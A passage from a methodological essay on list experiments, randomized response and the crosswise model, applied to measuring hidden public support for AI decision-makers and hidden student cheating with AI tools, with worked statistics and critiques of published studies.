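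When the lists came first, all five topics passed, but the lists affected the direct answers that followed. People whose list had included CNN were 13 percentage points more likely to say afterwards that they watched it, and the effect replicated in a new sample. Aronow and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing whether the list or the direct question comes first.

### Getting more precision from the same sample

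Control items cause most of the noise, so a researcher can reduce it by choosing items that partly cancel out, an idea Aronow and colleagues credit to the political scientist Adam Glynn. In the benefits list, someone who wants more spending doesn't also want less, so the two spending items together add zero or one to the count. If the items are otherwise unrelated, the standard deviation of the four-item count falls from 1 to about 0.6, and the margin of error with 2,000 people falls from 9 points to 6.

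But this reduces privacy somewhat. If counts on the four control items are nearly always one or two, a count of three on the longer list begins to reveal a respondent's view. At 25% support, someone who reports three on the benefits list has about a 76% chance of accepting AI decisions, compared with 33% if the four control items were unrelated and evenly split. A count of four reveals acceptance with certainty for anyone whose views on spending are consistent. Most respondents won't work this out, but a judge or a civil servant might.

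In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different control items. Half of the respondents see the AI statement in the first list and the other half see it in the second, and the researcher averages the estimates from the two lists. Because everyone gives information about the AI statement, the variance is about half that of a single list experiment, according to Blair and colleagues. If one list gives an estimate of 10% and the other 40%, the control items are probably affecting the answers.

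Aronow and colleagues' own remedy is to ask everyone the direct question as well. People who openly say yes need no list, so the researcher counts them as supporters and uses the list only to find supporters among those who said no:

combined estimate = *P* + (1 − *P*) × (difference in average counts among those who said no)

where *P* is the share who said yes directly. In their first study this cut the variance by between 14% and 67%, with the largest savings where many people had said yes.

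The combined estimate requires that nobody falsely claims the sensitive view. This assumption is reasonable for tax evasion but doubtful for AI at work, where some staff may feign enthusiasm. The formula would count them as real supporters and overestimate support. The combined estimate is also unsuitable where answering yes to a direct question could endanger someone, as Aronow and colleagues point out.

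The table compares these designs for 2,000 people, with 25% support and a standard deviation of 1 unless the items are opposed.

| Design | 95% margin, in points | People needed to detect a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list | 8.8 | 3,100 |
| List with opposed spending items | 6.0 | 1,400 |
| Double list | 6.2 | 1,600 |
| List combined with direct answers | 7.8 | 2,400 |
| Direct question alone | 1.9 | Cannot detect one |

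### How careless answers create hidden support

None of these remedies deals with people who don't read the question. Suppose a share *q* of respondents pick a number at random. With four items they choose from zero to four, and their average is 2. With five items they choose from zero to five, and their average is 2.5. The difference is half an item, as if half of them accepted AI decisions. The attentive people still contribute their true share, so

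estimate = (1 − *q*)*T* + *q*/2

If 5% truly accept AI making the final decision and 20% answer at random, the list experiment's estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 10% = 14%. A direct question that correctly found 5% would then appear to miss 9 points of support, even though nobody had hidden their view. A larger sample makes this false gap more likely to be statistically significant. With about 4,000 people, it would be significant roughly four times in five.

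The error equals *q*(½ − *T*), so it pulls every estimate towards 50%. It therefore inflates support most for unpopular proposals, and AI authority is unpopular in nearly every poll.

Random answering affects the difference in means equally at any list length, because random answers average *J*/2 on a list of *J* items and (*J* + 1)/2 on a list with one more, which is always a difference of one half. Ahlquist (2017) identified the problem of random answering in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, but suggested that it fades as lists get longer.

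Careless people may follow other habits, with different results. These are the estimates when 20% of respondents are careless:

| What careless people do | True support 5% | True support 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any number at random | 14% | 70% |
| Always pick the highest number | 24% | 80% |
| Always pick the same number, such as two | 4% | 60% |

In a 2013 survey of 3,000 people on YouGov's online panel, Ahlquist and two colleagues included a list with the statement that the respondent had been abducted by extraterrestrials. In the group that saw this statement, 2.4% claimed all five items, including the abduction, jury service and a tax audit, all in the same year. But the difference in means between the groups was close to zero. It would have been about 10% if 20% of respondents had answered at random, so careless answering on that scale seems unlikely in this survey.

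Aronow and colleagues' data look worse. They measured ten increases among people who had said yes directly, and eight were below one. Their average, weighted by precision, is about 0.88, which is what the formula predicts if roughly a quarter of respondents answered at random. This calculation is rough, and false answers to the direct question would have a similar effect. Still, 20% isn't an extreme assumption for a cheap online sample.

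A researcher can estimate the size of the problem by giving a third group a list whose fifth item is false for everyone, as Ahlquist and his colleagues did with alien abduction. If people answer at random, twice the estimate for that item gives *q*, and the researcher can solve the formula for *T*. But the estimate of *q* is so noisy that the correction may add more error than it removes.

A simpler solution is to add the false item to the four-item list, so that both halves see five items. Random answers then average 2.5 in both halves and cancel out. In the example above, the estimate would be 4% instead of 14%, closer to the true 5%. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, mentions such placebo-controlled lists.

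Careless answers distort the regression models that many analysts use to find out which kinds of people hold a sensitive view even more than they distort the difference in means. The most popular is a maximum-likelihood model, which is fitted by finding the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. It assumes that everyone who reports the highest possible count is truthfully admitting the sensitive view. On a well-designed list, very few people give that answer, and many of those who do are careless. Ahlquist simulated surveys in which 12% of people held the sensitive view and 3% of respondents gave the maximum regardless of their views. The model overestimated the view by about 15 points, more than twice the error of the difference in means. With no careless answers and a carefully designed list, the model could instead underestimate the view.

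Blair, Chou and Imai (2019), in *List Experiments with Measurement Error*, agree that inattention can distort the standard model's estimates, especially when the sensitive trait is rare, and offer tools to detect and reduce these errors. Ahlquist advises starting with the difference in means and distrusting the model when fewer than about 20 to 25 people give the maximum count.

### Judging the gaps in Populace's index

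The best-known recent claim that Americans hide their views comes from list experiments. The *Social Pressure Index* (2024), from the Massachusetts think tank Populace, compares "public" answers to direct questions about 64 statements with "private" estimates from lists. YouGov ran the survey online with a main sample of 7,144 adults. Each list had three control items. None of the statements is about AI, but one is about who should make decisions.

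| Statement, shortened | Direct | List |
|---|---|---|
| I trust the government to tell me the truth | 22% | 4% |
| Society is better off when individuals, not experts, make decisions | 67% | 75% |
| We live in a mostly fair society | 37% | 7% |
| I support defunding the police | 18% | 2% |
| I support the Black Lives Matter movement | 48% | 58% |
| Companies should hire the most qualified person | 73% | 75% |
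| The Holocaust is a myth | 6% | 1% |

Populace gives a margin of error of 1.2 points for the main sample, which is the margin for a direct question. A list experiment in which all 7,144 people took part would have a margin of about 4.6 points if the counts had a standard deviation of 1. Axios' *Study*, a news article about Populace's 2022 survey, warned readers that list results don't have the usual margin of error.

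The 18-point gap in trust is far larger than 4.6 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The 8-point gap on experts is less certain, because it would exceed its margin of error only if at least 2,400 people had answered the lists for that statement. With 64 statements to cover, Populace may well have shown each one to only part of the sample.

Random answering to the lists can't explain either gap. It pulls estimates towards 50%, and both list figures are further from 50% than the direct ones. If anything, it would make the measured gaps smaller than the true ones. People who always report the same number push estimates down, but about 80% of respondents would have to do this to turn 22% into 4%.

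Other errors could produce the trust gap. People who see a statement about trusting the government might become more cynical about the other items and count fewer of them. If 18 in every 100 people dropped one item for this reason, the list would give an estimate of 4% when true trust was 22%. The gap could also appear without anyone hiding their views, because people may apply a higher standard when counting. Someone who trusts the government a little might choose "agree" when asked directly but leave the statement out of a quick count.

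The statistical model is another possible cause. Populace used regressions to estimate private opinion within groups. For trust in government, its private figures for men, women, three party groups, five income bands and five generations all lie between 2% and 7%. Simple differences in means for groups of that size would vary much more, and a few would probably fall below zero. The narrow range suggests that Populace used a model that can't give negative values, and Ahlquist found that estimates from one such model can drift towards zero. If the overall 4% came from a model like that, it could be too low.

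People were plausibly being more candid. The gaps run in both directions, up for Black Lives Matter and down for defunding the police, so an error that always lowers counts can't explain them all. The two methods nearly agree on hiring the most qualified person, a view most people will state openly. In the same survey, 61% said they had avoided voicing beliefs in the past year because others might find them offensive. Blair and colleagues' results suggest that people also falsely profess loyalty to authoritarian governments.

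Todd Rose, who founded Populace, said in an interview with Weigel (2025), *Todd Rose knows your private opinions*, that Populace had predicted Donald Trump's share of the 2024 popular vote to within half a point, six months ahead. This single success is weak evidence for the method, because even an unbiased list experiment with 7,000 people would come that close only about one time in six.

The main weakness of the candour explanation is that it is unclear who would be pressuring these respondents. They answered online, with no interviewer, and 78% of them did not profess trust in the government. Distrust is the usual answer, so it is hard to see why nearly a fifth of Americans would pretend to trust the government. A gap of 18 points would also be larger than the average for authoritarian regimes, where the wrong answer can be dangerous. For the Holocaust figures, which are odder still,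 it seems much more likely that some people clicked "agree" carelessly or as a joke than that younger Americans feel social pressure to question the Holocaust, as Populace suggests they may.

Several gaps are also similar in size when put on the same scale. Suppose the lists were exactly right and a share *q* of people answered the direct questions by tossing a coin. The direct figure would again be (1 − *q*)*T* + *q*/2. To produce the observed gaps, *q* would have to be 39% for trust in government, 33% for defunding the police and 32% for experts. Such similar values on unrelated topics look more like a difference between two question formats than like three separate social pressures, although it isn't believable that a third of YouGov's panel answers direct questions at random and then reads the lists attentively. The pattern isn't universal, since no value of *q* can turn 58% into 48%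 for Black Lives Matter.

Private trust in government may well be lower than 22%, but 4% is not a credible measure without further checks. The raw counts for both halves of the sample, a list with an item that is false for everyone, and Aronow and colleagues' test would help to separate candour from the other explanations. Populace's 2025 survey of about 3,000 people needs the same caution. It found that 47% openly supported DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and 37% did so privately. A list experiment of that size has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the gap could be from about 3 to 17 points even if every assumption held.

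The wording of the statement about experts doesn't support the conclusion that Americans are secretly even more hostile to handing over decisions, and so to AI authority, than they admit. It contrasts individuals deciding for themselves with experts deciding "for everyone", whereas claimants never decide their own benefit claims. A person could dislike rule by experts and still prefer an AI system to a caseworker.

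## What list experiments on AI use have found

Researchers have mostly used list experiments on AI to estimate how many students cheat with it. The results concern hidden use, not approval of AI making decisions.

The largest indirect study of AI cheating appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities in spring 2024. They estimated that at least 9% of the students who used generative AI had used it to cheat, as Kapoor reports in an interview with Chirikov for the university. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so that is roughly 6% of everyone surveyed. The estimate was 7% for monthly users and 26% for daily users. Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often.

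Chirikov told Kapoor that the team used an "indirect survey method" to make honest answers easier, and Kapoor's account mentions no direct question about cheating. Without direct answers to compare it with, the 9% can't show how much cheating students would hide if asked openly. If the method was a standard list experiment, some 63,000 AI users would give a margin of error of about 1.6 points, but a large sample doesn't reduce the distortion from random answering. If 10% of students answered at random, an estimate of 9% would mean a true figure of about 4%. The gap between monthly and daily users would remain, at about 2% and 23%.

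### Two studies that also asked directly

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a survey of 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam, conducted in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The students had good reason to be careful in their answers, because their own schools sent out the survey through internal management systems and regularly reminded them that cheating once meant failing the subject and cheating again could mean expulsion.

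Each student counted how many statements on a list they agreed with. Every list included four ordinary statements, such as having received an A in any subject. For a third of the students, the list also included having cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT, and for another third, it included intending to do so in future. The rest saw only the four ordinary statements, then answered direct yes-or-no questions about both past cheating and intentions.

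When asked directly, 9.6% of respondents admitted to cheating, while the list estimate was 23.7%. Nguyen and Goto describe this as almost three times as many cheaters, but the 14-point gap has a standard error of 7 points, so its 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 28 points. The true ratio could be from about one to nearly four.

A British study, Newton's *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (2025), found a similar gap among undergraduates recruited in August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research anonymously. Asked directly, 8.9% said they had used AI tools to cheat in the past 12 months, while the list experiment put the share at 21.9%. The 13-point gap has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so it too is only just distinguishable from zero.

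Pooling the two studies gives an average gap of 13.5 points, with an interval from about 4 to 23. This is reasonable evidence that lists produce higher estimates of AI cheating than direct questions do, but the size of the gap is less certain. Each study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap was at least about 18 or 19 points, and significant gaps found in studies this small are often overestimates.

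Random answering probably isn't the main cause. In Vietnam, only 2.1% of students whose list included past cheating reported the maximum of five. People picking a number from zero to five at random would choose five a sixth of the time, so they could have made up at most about 13% of that group. That share would add about 5 points to a true figure of 9.6%, leaving 9 points of the gap unexplained. In Britain, only one person in a control group of about 600 reported the maximum of six, so random answering must have been rare. Newton used paid participants and rejected those who failed two attention checks.

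However, some people misunderstand the counting task. One of Newton's checks listed six statements, of which only "I am a living human being" could be true. The right answer was one, but many people in the pilot entered five because the true statement was fifth on the list. Newton then reworded the instructions and added an example.

Newton also changed the answer options to guard against floor and ceiling effects. Participants with the seven-item list chose "0 or 7" if they agreed with none or all of the statements, and Newton counted all such answers as zero. This introduces almost no error because so few people agree with all seven statements.

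The British design is weaker because the two groups answered at different times. Newton recruited about 100 people to one version of the survey, closed it, and then opened the other. The groups had similar demographics, but people who respond within minutes of an advert may differ from those who come later. If the average number of ordinary statements selected differed by even 0.1 between the groups, the cheating estimate would be off by 10 percentage points.

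Neither study put the direct question to people who had seen the sensitive statement. This kept the list from influencing the direct answers, but it ruled out Aronow and colleagues' check, which requires people in both groups who openly admit to the behaviour.

### An estimate below zero

Nguyen and Goto also compared groups of students, and their appendix gives an impossible negative estimate of the share of cheaters among women in their first two years. Women with the cheating statement on their list reported an average of 1.775 items, while those without it reported 1.875, so the estimated share is −10%, with a standard error of 12.7 points.

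If few of these women had cheated, chance alone would often push the estimate below zero, so a negative estimate doesn't imply an arithmetic error. But the interval runs up to about 15%, so some of them may have cheated. Nguyen and Goto report "no proof of cheating" in this group and contrast it with an estimate of 33% for women in later years. The difference of 43 points is statistically significant, but its interval runs from about 3 to 83 points, and 10 of the 43 points come from the estimate being below zero, which is impossible for an actual share.

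The paper also recommends stringent management of female students in their final years. The data are too weak to support this, especially as the difference is one of many tested across sex, year, ethnicity and subject.

### Confessing to the past and announcing a plan

In the Vietnamese study, the list experiment and the direct question gave almost the same estimate of how many students intended to cheat, at 21.6% and 22.5%. The list estimate for past cheating was also close to 21.6%, but only 9.6% of students admitted to past cheating when asked directly. The same 457 students answered both direct questions, so sampling error can hardly explain the gap between 9.6% and 22.5%.

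The obvious explanation is that a school can fail a student who admits to having used ChatGPT in a test, while a student who only plans to use it hasn't yet broken a rule. This fits the records discussed earlier, in which people often denied behaviour that carried a penalty.

Another explanation is that students answered both direct questions honestly. ChatGPT was new, and more students may have planned to cheat with it than had already done so. Chance and careless answering would then have inflated the list estimate for past cheating. The gap is about 15 points larger for past cheating than for intentions, with a standard error of almost 8, so the data favor concealment but are not conclusive.

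### What students count as cheating

A list and a direct question can disagree for reasons other than concealment. Newton's direct question had a third option, for students who had used AI tools but didn't know if it was cheating, and 9.4% chose it. The list had no such option, so an unsure student had to either count the statement or leave it out. If all of them counted it, the comparable direct figure would be 18.3%, and the gap would shrink from 13 points to under 4. Some students may have chosen "don't know" as a milder way to confess, which would itself be a kind of concealment, and the survey can't distinguish them from students who were unsure.

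Newton's students also disagreed about what counted as cheating. One had AI turn research notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, and considered this cheating. Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said this wasn't cheating. A third said that asking ChatGPT questions when stuck had been cheating. Yet 85% of the sample agreed that they knew their university's rules on AI.

The table shows the items in shortened form.

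| Sample | Sensitive item | Indirect estimate | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 2023 | Had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT | 23.7% | 9.6% |
| Vietnam, 2023 | Intend to cheat in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| UK, 2024 | Used AI tools to cheat on university assessments in the past year | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| US, 2024, AI users only | Submitted AI content as own work, knowing it may not be allowed | 9% | None reported |

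The Vietnamese and British items require students to judge their own conduct. The American item describes an act, but students still have to recognise that it might be against the rules, which is one reason Chirikov calls the figures conservative. Among AI users alone, Newton's list estimate was 26.4% (interval about 12% to 41%), clearly above the American 9%. Country and recruitment may account for some of the difference, but the American item also covers less. Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University point out in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) that the item leaves out students who use AI to answer questions with a single correct answer. They suggest that this could explain the estimate of only 5% for biology students, since large biology courses rely on such questions.

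The wording of a question may affect how many students admit to misusing AI more than hiding their individual answers does. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey on AI in computing education, found that when asked directly, only 51.2% of university students said they had never used generative AI inappropriately. That means up to 49% had, compared with the 9% of Newton's sample who openly admitted to cheating. The samples differ, but this 40-point gap between two direct questions is about three times the gap between Newton's direct question and list experiment.

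*Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students* (Bazer, 2025) is a registered plan for two list experiments with 600 education students at the University of the Philippines, using four ordinary statements and one about using AI tools. The registry entry lists no results. With 300 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, a single list would have a margin of error of 16 points, and a gap would need to be about 23 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

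The neutral wording also creates a different problem if most of the Philippine students use AI. Random answering would then pull the list estimate down, and students who told the truth when asked directly would seem to have exaggerated. In Britain, 81% of Newton's participants openly reported using at least one AI tool, and *Underreporting of AI use*, a University of Chicago study that compares students' reports about themselves and their peers, suggests that open reports may be too low.

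### From hidden use to AI authority

The prevalence figures don't measure how many people accept AI holding authority. A student who submits a chatbot's essay has delegated the writing, but a lecturer still decides the grade. The 13-point gaps don't apply to attitudes toward AI authority either, because they come from questions about misconduct that a university can punish.

The question about intentions is more like a question about whether AI should decide benefit claims, because neither asks people to admit a past offence. On average, the Vietnamese students showed no sign of hiding their plans to use ChatGPT. This is only mildly reassuring for ordinary polls about AI authority, because the interval for the gap between the direct and list estimates runs from about −15 to +13 points.

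Unsure respondents pose the same problem here, because many of YouGov's respondents weren't sure about AI making ethical decisions or judging court cases. An analyst who compares the list estimate only with the share who openly say yes could find a large gap that is mostly indecision. Reporting the gap twice, once with the unsure counted as yes and once as no, would be safer.

No one appears to have published a list experiment on whether people approve of AI decision-makers. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) gave language models, not people, lists containing statements such as "Mass surveillance can sometimes be justified." Chupilkin also added an obviously false statement, that the sun rises in the west, to some lists and confirmed that it didn't raise the average count. The studies of student cheating lack this check, and a study of human opinion on AI authority would need it. Such a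 study would also need a much larger sample than the cheating studies if the bias is smaller.

The closest study, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (2021), used a different indirect method. Its 529 respondents, mostly students in seven countries, considered unavoidable car crashes in which the driver had chosen to hit one group of pedestrians and spare another. They rated each choice from one to five stars. Some respondents saw a mixture of human and AI drivers, but most saw only one kind, so their individual ratings couldn't reveal a bias against AI. On average, the AI's choices scored 0.1 stars higher than the human drivers', a difference that could be due to chance.

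The same people then rated a general statement that it is acceptable to allow either experienced drivers or autonomous cars to make ethical decisions. Autonomous cars scored about 0.7 stars lower than experienced drivers. This statement measures approval of AI holding the highest level of authority, because a decision made in a crash can't be appealed.

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko also varied the wording of the statement. Acceptance of autonomous cars rose by 0.4 stars when the statement asked for a personal opinion regardless of what society may think. Asking what society thinks produced nearly the same answers as the plain version. They conclude that people answering the plain version largely report what they believe society accepts. If so, ordinary polls could understate private acceptance of AI authority.

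The evidence for this is weak. The statistical model assumes that the wording had no effect on answers about human drivers, so the 0.4 stars may partly reflect a general tendency to agree more when asked for a personal opinion. Most of the students gave an ID or email address to qualify for a prize, so even their "personal" answers were professed attitudes. The star ratings also measure something different from the general statement, since a respondent could think that the AI spared the right pedestrians and still object to letting a machine choose.

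## Randomized response and the crosswise question

Unlike a list experiment, randomized response asks everyone the sensitive question and adds noise with a chance device whose odds are known. Warner (1965) introduced the method in *Randomized Response*, using a spinner.

### A spinner with known odds

Suppose an interviewer wants to know whether Ruth, the library assistant, would let an AI system decide routine disability claims, subject to appeal to a human. Ruth gets a spinner. The statement "I would let an AI decide" covers three-quarters of its dial, and "I would not let an AI decide" covers the rest. She spins it out of the interviewer's sight, then says "yes" if the statement it lands on is true of her and "no" if it isn't. A "yes" could therefore come from someone who accepts the proposal or from someone who rejects it.

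Let *p* be the chance of landing on the first statement (in lower case, to keep it apart from the professed share *P*). People who accept the proposal say yes when the spinner lands on the first statement, and people who reject it say yes when it lands on the second. If *T* is the share who privately accept, the share saying yes is

*Y* = *T* × *p* + (1 − *T*) × (1 − *p*)

and solving for *T* gives the estimate

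*T̂* = (*Y* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

If true support is 25% and *p* = 0.75, 18.75% of the sample say yes because they accept the proposal and got the first statement. Another 18.75% say yes because they reject it and got the second. In total, 37.5% say yes, and the formula recovers the true support as (0.375 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.25.

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

Var(*T̂*) = *T*(1 − *T*)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/[(2*p* − 1)²*n*]

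The variance of the estimate has two parts, the ordinary sampling variance of a direct question and the variance added by the spinner. With 2,000 people, these are 0.1875/2,000 and 0.75/2,000, so the total is five times the variance of a direct question. The 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 for a direct question and 9 for a standard list experiment.

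By the standard that Blair and colleagues applied to list experiments, this spinner is better than a direct question once the bias in direct answers exceeds about 2.7 points with 1,000 respondents, or 1.9 points with 2,000. The corresponding thresholds for the list experiment were 5.6 and 3.9 points. Warner made a similar comparison for a survey of 1,000 people, 60% of whom belong to some group. If one in ten members deny it, the estimate from a direct question is 6 points too low on average. A spinner with *p* = 0.7 then has 40% of the direct question's mean squared error, which combines bias with random error. Both calculations assume that people cooperate fully once they have a spinner, which Warner left to be tested by experiment.

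Moving *p* towards 0.5 protects respondents better but makes the estimate less precise. These figures are for 2,000 people and 25% support:

| Chance of the first statement (*p*) | Chance that someone who says yes accepts | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | No estimate possible |
| 0.6 | 33% | 10.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 1 (a direct question) | 100% | 1.9 |

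When *p* is 0.5, a "yes" gives no information about the person who gave it, so the answers are useless to the researcher. At 0.6, the spinner still produces noisier estimates than a standard list experiment. The best choice is the highest *p* that respondents will trust, and a researcher needs a pilot survey to find it.

### Forced answers and people who disobey

*Unraveling honest responding*, a 2026 review of ways to reduce socially desirable answers, gives an example of the forced-response version. In the instructions that *Unraveling honest responding* reproduces, respondents draw a card and keep it hidden. Anyone with a one or a two must say yes, whatever the truth, and anyone with a three or a four must say no. Everyone else answers honestly. In a 40-card Spanish pack, which has the numbers one to seven and three picture cards in each suit, a fifth of the cards force a yes and a fifth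 force a no. The share saying yes is therefore

*Y* = 0.2 + 0.6*T*

or 35% when support is 25%. Someone who accepts the proposal says yes with probability 0.8, and someone who rejects it does so with probability 0.2. A spinner with *p* = 0.8 has the same odds, so the two designs are equally private and equally precise.

The card version is easier to explain, because nobody has to answer a negated statement, but it may be harder to obey. A person who would never let an AI decide may have to tell a stranger "yes" because of a card. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) point out in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* that in some forced-response surveys, distrustful respondents have said no regardless of their instructions or the truth. If 20% of people did this, the estimate would be 13% when true support was 25%, and about −3% when true support was 5%.

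John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) obtained negative estimates like this in several of the nine experiments in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. In most of the experiments, randomized response also gave lower estimates than direct questions. They attribute the problem to innocent respondents, who worry that others will interpret a harmless answer as an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers presented it that way. A simple change to the procedure, meant to ease the worry, reduced the problem.

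Refusal to give a forced "yes" matters more in surveys of hidden AI use than in surveys of opinions about AI authority. Accepting an AI decision-maker isn't an offence, so a citizen who rejects the idea has little to fear from a forced "yes". But in a survey run by their employer, an employee who has never used a forbidden chatbot could draw a card that requires them to say they have. Many would say no instead, and the estimate of AI use would be too low.

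Some versions replace the forced answers with statements that are obviously true or false, according to *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (2026), a meta-analysis. A respondent can then say "yes" to "A week has seven days" without lying. Another option is to correct for disobedience statistically. In *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response*, Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden (2024) describe a "cheater detection" model that gives two groups different odds. The share of yes answers in each group gives one equation, and the two equations together are enough to estimate how many people hold the view and answer honestly, and how many say no regardless. They don't show what the people who always say no think. In the doping meta-analysis, six of the nine applications of forced response used a model of this kind, which suggests that researchers in that field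 expect some respondents to disobey the instructions.

Evidence on whether randomization makes people more honest is mixed. In Blume, Lai and Lim's laboratory test (*Eliciting Private Information with Noise*), people told the truth significantly more often with randomization than without it. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried the technique on voter turnout, which people tend to overstate, so greater honesty should have lowered the estimates. But the estimates from online surveys were implausibly high. Holbrook and Krosnick concluded that respondents weren't following the procedure properly and questioned whether the technique had ever worked.

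### Asking only whether two answers match

The crosswise model replaces the spinner with a fact that the respondent knows and the researcher doesn't. Respondents read two statements and report only whether their answers match. An item on AI authority could follow the format that Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, reproduce from a study of bribery in Costa Rica:

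> Please read both statements, then choose one answer below.
>
> A. I would let an AI system decide routine disability benefit claims, with appeals going to a human official.
>
> B. My mother's birthday falls in the last three months of the year.
>
> - Both statements are true, or neither is true
> - Exactly one statement is true
> - I can't answer for at least one of the statements

Statement B uses a mother's birthday because an employer or a court administrator may have the respondent's own on file. About a quarter of people have a mother born in those months, but the researcher should check this share against birth records. If support is 25%, an error of one percentage point in that share shifts the estimate by about one percentage point. The software should randomize the order of the first two options.

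The share who choose "both or neither" follows the same formula as *Y*, except that *p* is now the chance that statement B is true. With *p* = 0.25 and true support of 25%, that share is 62.5%, and (0.625 + 0.25 − 1) / (−0.5) again gives 0.25. As *When to Protect* points out, the crosswise model is mathematically identical to one version of randomized response. With 2,000 people, its margin of error is about 4 points, the same as for a spinner with *p* = 0.75.

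The third option is there because many people have no settled view on AI. In YouGov's poll, 23% weren't sure how AI compares with professionals at judging court cases. If a similar share had no view on disability claims and, without a third option, picked one of the first two at random, half of them would appear to accept the proposal, adding 11.5 points to apparent private support.

Defenders of the crosswise model are nearly right that it gives respondents no safe answer, unlike forced response, where "no" is safe. "Both or neither" is safer than "exactly one", though few web survey respondents will work that out. At 25% support, 10% of the people who answer "both or neither" accept the proposal, compared with half of those who answer "exactly one".

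### False positives on questions with a known answer

Early tests of the crosswise model were favourable. *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2020) quotes several of the verdicts, including one that the model was "a promising alternative" to older forms of randomized response. Most of these tests found that the model produced higher estimates of disreputable behaviour than direct questions did, and treated the higher estimates as more accurate. That is reasonable only if the model doesn't count anyone as having done something they didn't do.

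Höglinger and Diekmann checked this with questions to which almost everyone's true answer was no. They surveyed 1,685 members of a German online panel about organ donation and health. A random third answered directly, and the rest answered crosswise questions after careful instructions and a practice item. Two of the five topics were whether the person had ever received a donated organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America.

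When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%, respectively. In the same survey, the crosswise estimate of excessive drinking was 12 points higher than the direct one, which earlier researchers would have taken as a success. Given the transplant result, it is hard to know how much of that difference came from more honest answers.

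Höglinger and Diekmann also compared people's answers about a school-leaving qualification with what they had reported earlier. Of those without the trait, 7% were wrongly counted as having it. The overall estimate still looked accurate because false denials almost exactly cancelled out these false admissions. Agreement with a known total is therefore weak evidence that individual answers are right.

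They found no single cause that explained the whole error. Some of the unrelated questions may not have had the expected odds, there was no "don't know" option, and some people rushed through the instructions, but each accounted for only part of the error. Random answering pulls crosswise estimates towards 50% by the same formula as in a list experiment. If about 13% of the panel had answered at random, both false estimates would have been around 6.5%, close to what the survey found.

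### Correcting for careless answers

Atsusaka and Stevenson defend the crosswise model by arguing that careless answers are probably the main source of false positives and that researchers can correct for them. Earlier estimates of the share of respondents who answer carelessly range from 12% to 30%. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019) gave the 30% estimate in *Pouring water into wine* and considered the problem a serious limit on the method.

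The correction requires one more crosswise question, called an anchor, with a sensitive statement whose true share the researcher already knows. For the AI survey, the statement could be "An AI judge has sent me to prison", paired with "My best friend was born in January, February or March". The first is false for everyone and the second is true for about a quarter of people, so 75% of attentive respondents should choose "both or neither". Careless respondents choose it half the time if the order of the options is random. If *M* is the share who choose it and *q* is the careless share, then

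1 − *q* = (*M* − 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.25)

Suppose *M* is 70%. The attentive share is then 0.2/0.25 = 80%, and *q* is 20%. If the uncorrected estimate for AI deciding claims is 14%, the corrected one is

(*T̂* − *q*/2) / (1 − *q*) = (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 5%

The correction assumes that people are equally careless on both questions and that neither question affects answers to the other. Atsusaka and Stevenson recommend randomizing the order of the questions and making them alike in appearance, topic and sensitivity. The prison statement is on the right topic, but it is odd enough that people might read it more closely than the real question, which would make the correction too small.

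Because *q* is an estimate, the correction also adds noise. In this example with 2,000 people, the margin of error rises from about 4 points to nearly 7, so the corrected 5% is compatible with values from zero to almost 12%.

Atsusaka and Stevenson's main evidence comes from simulations, in which the corrected estimates were accurate and the ordinary ones were too high. Simulated respondents behave as the model assumes, so this shows that the algebra is correct but not that real people answer that way. The simulations also covered cases in which people with the sensitive trait were more likely to be careless. But a random answer contains no information about what the respondent thinks, so it is safer to interpret the corrected figure as opinion among attentive respondents. People bored by a question about benefit claims may hold different views from those who read it carefully.

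An alternative is to drop everyone who fails a comprehension check. Atsusaka and Stevenson object that this distorts the result if careless respondents differ from the rest, although their own correction doesn't really avoid that problem. The correction's clearer advantage is that researchers don't have to identify which respondents were careless.

An extended crosswise design detects a different error, the tendency to tick the same option whatever it says. Half the sample gets an unrelated statement that is usually false, and the other half gets one that is usually true. If people have this tendency, the two halves give conflicting estimates. Random ticking biases both estimates equally, so comparing them does not reveal it. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) addresses this problem. For surveys with several sensitive topics, *The Crosswise Model for Surveys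 on Sensitive Topics* (Gregori, De Jong and Pieters, 2024) provides a general framework for selecting items and analysing the answers.

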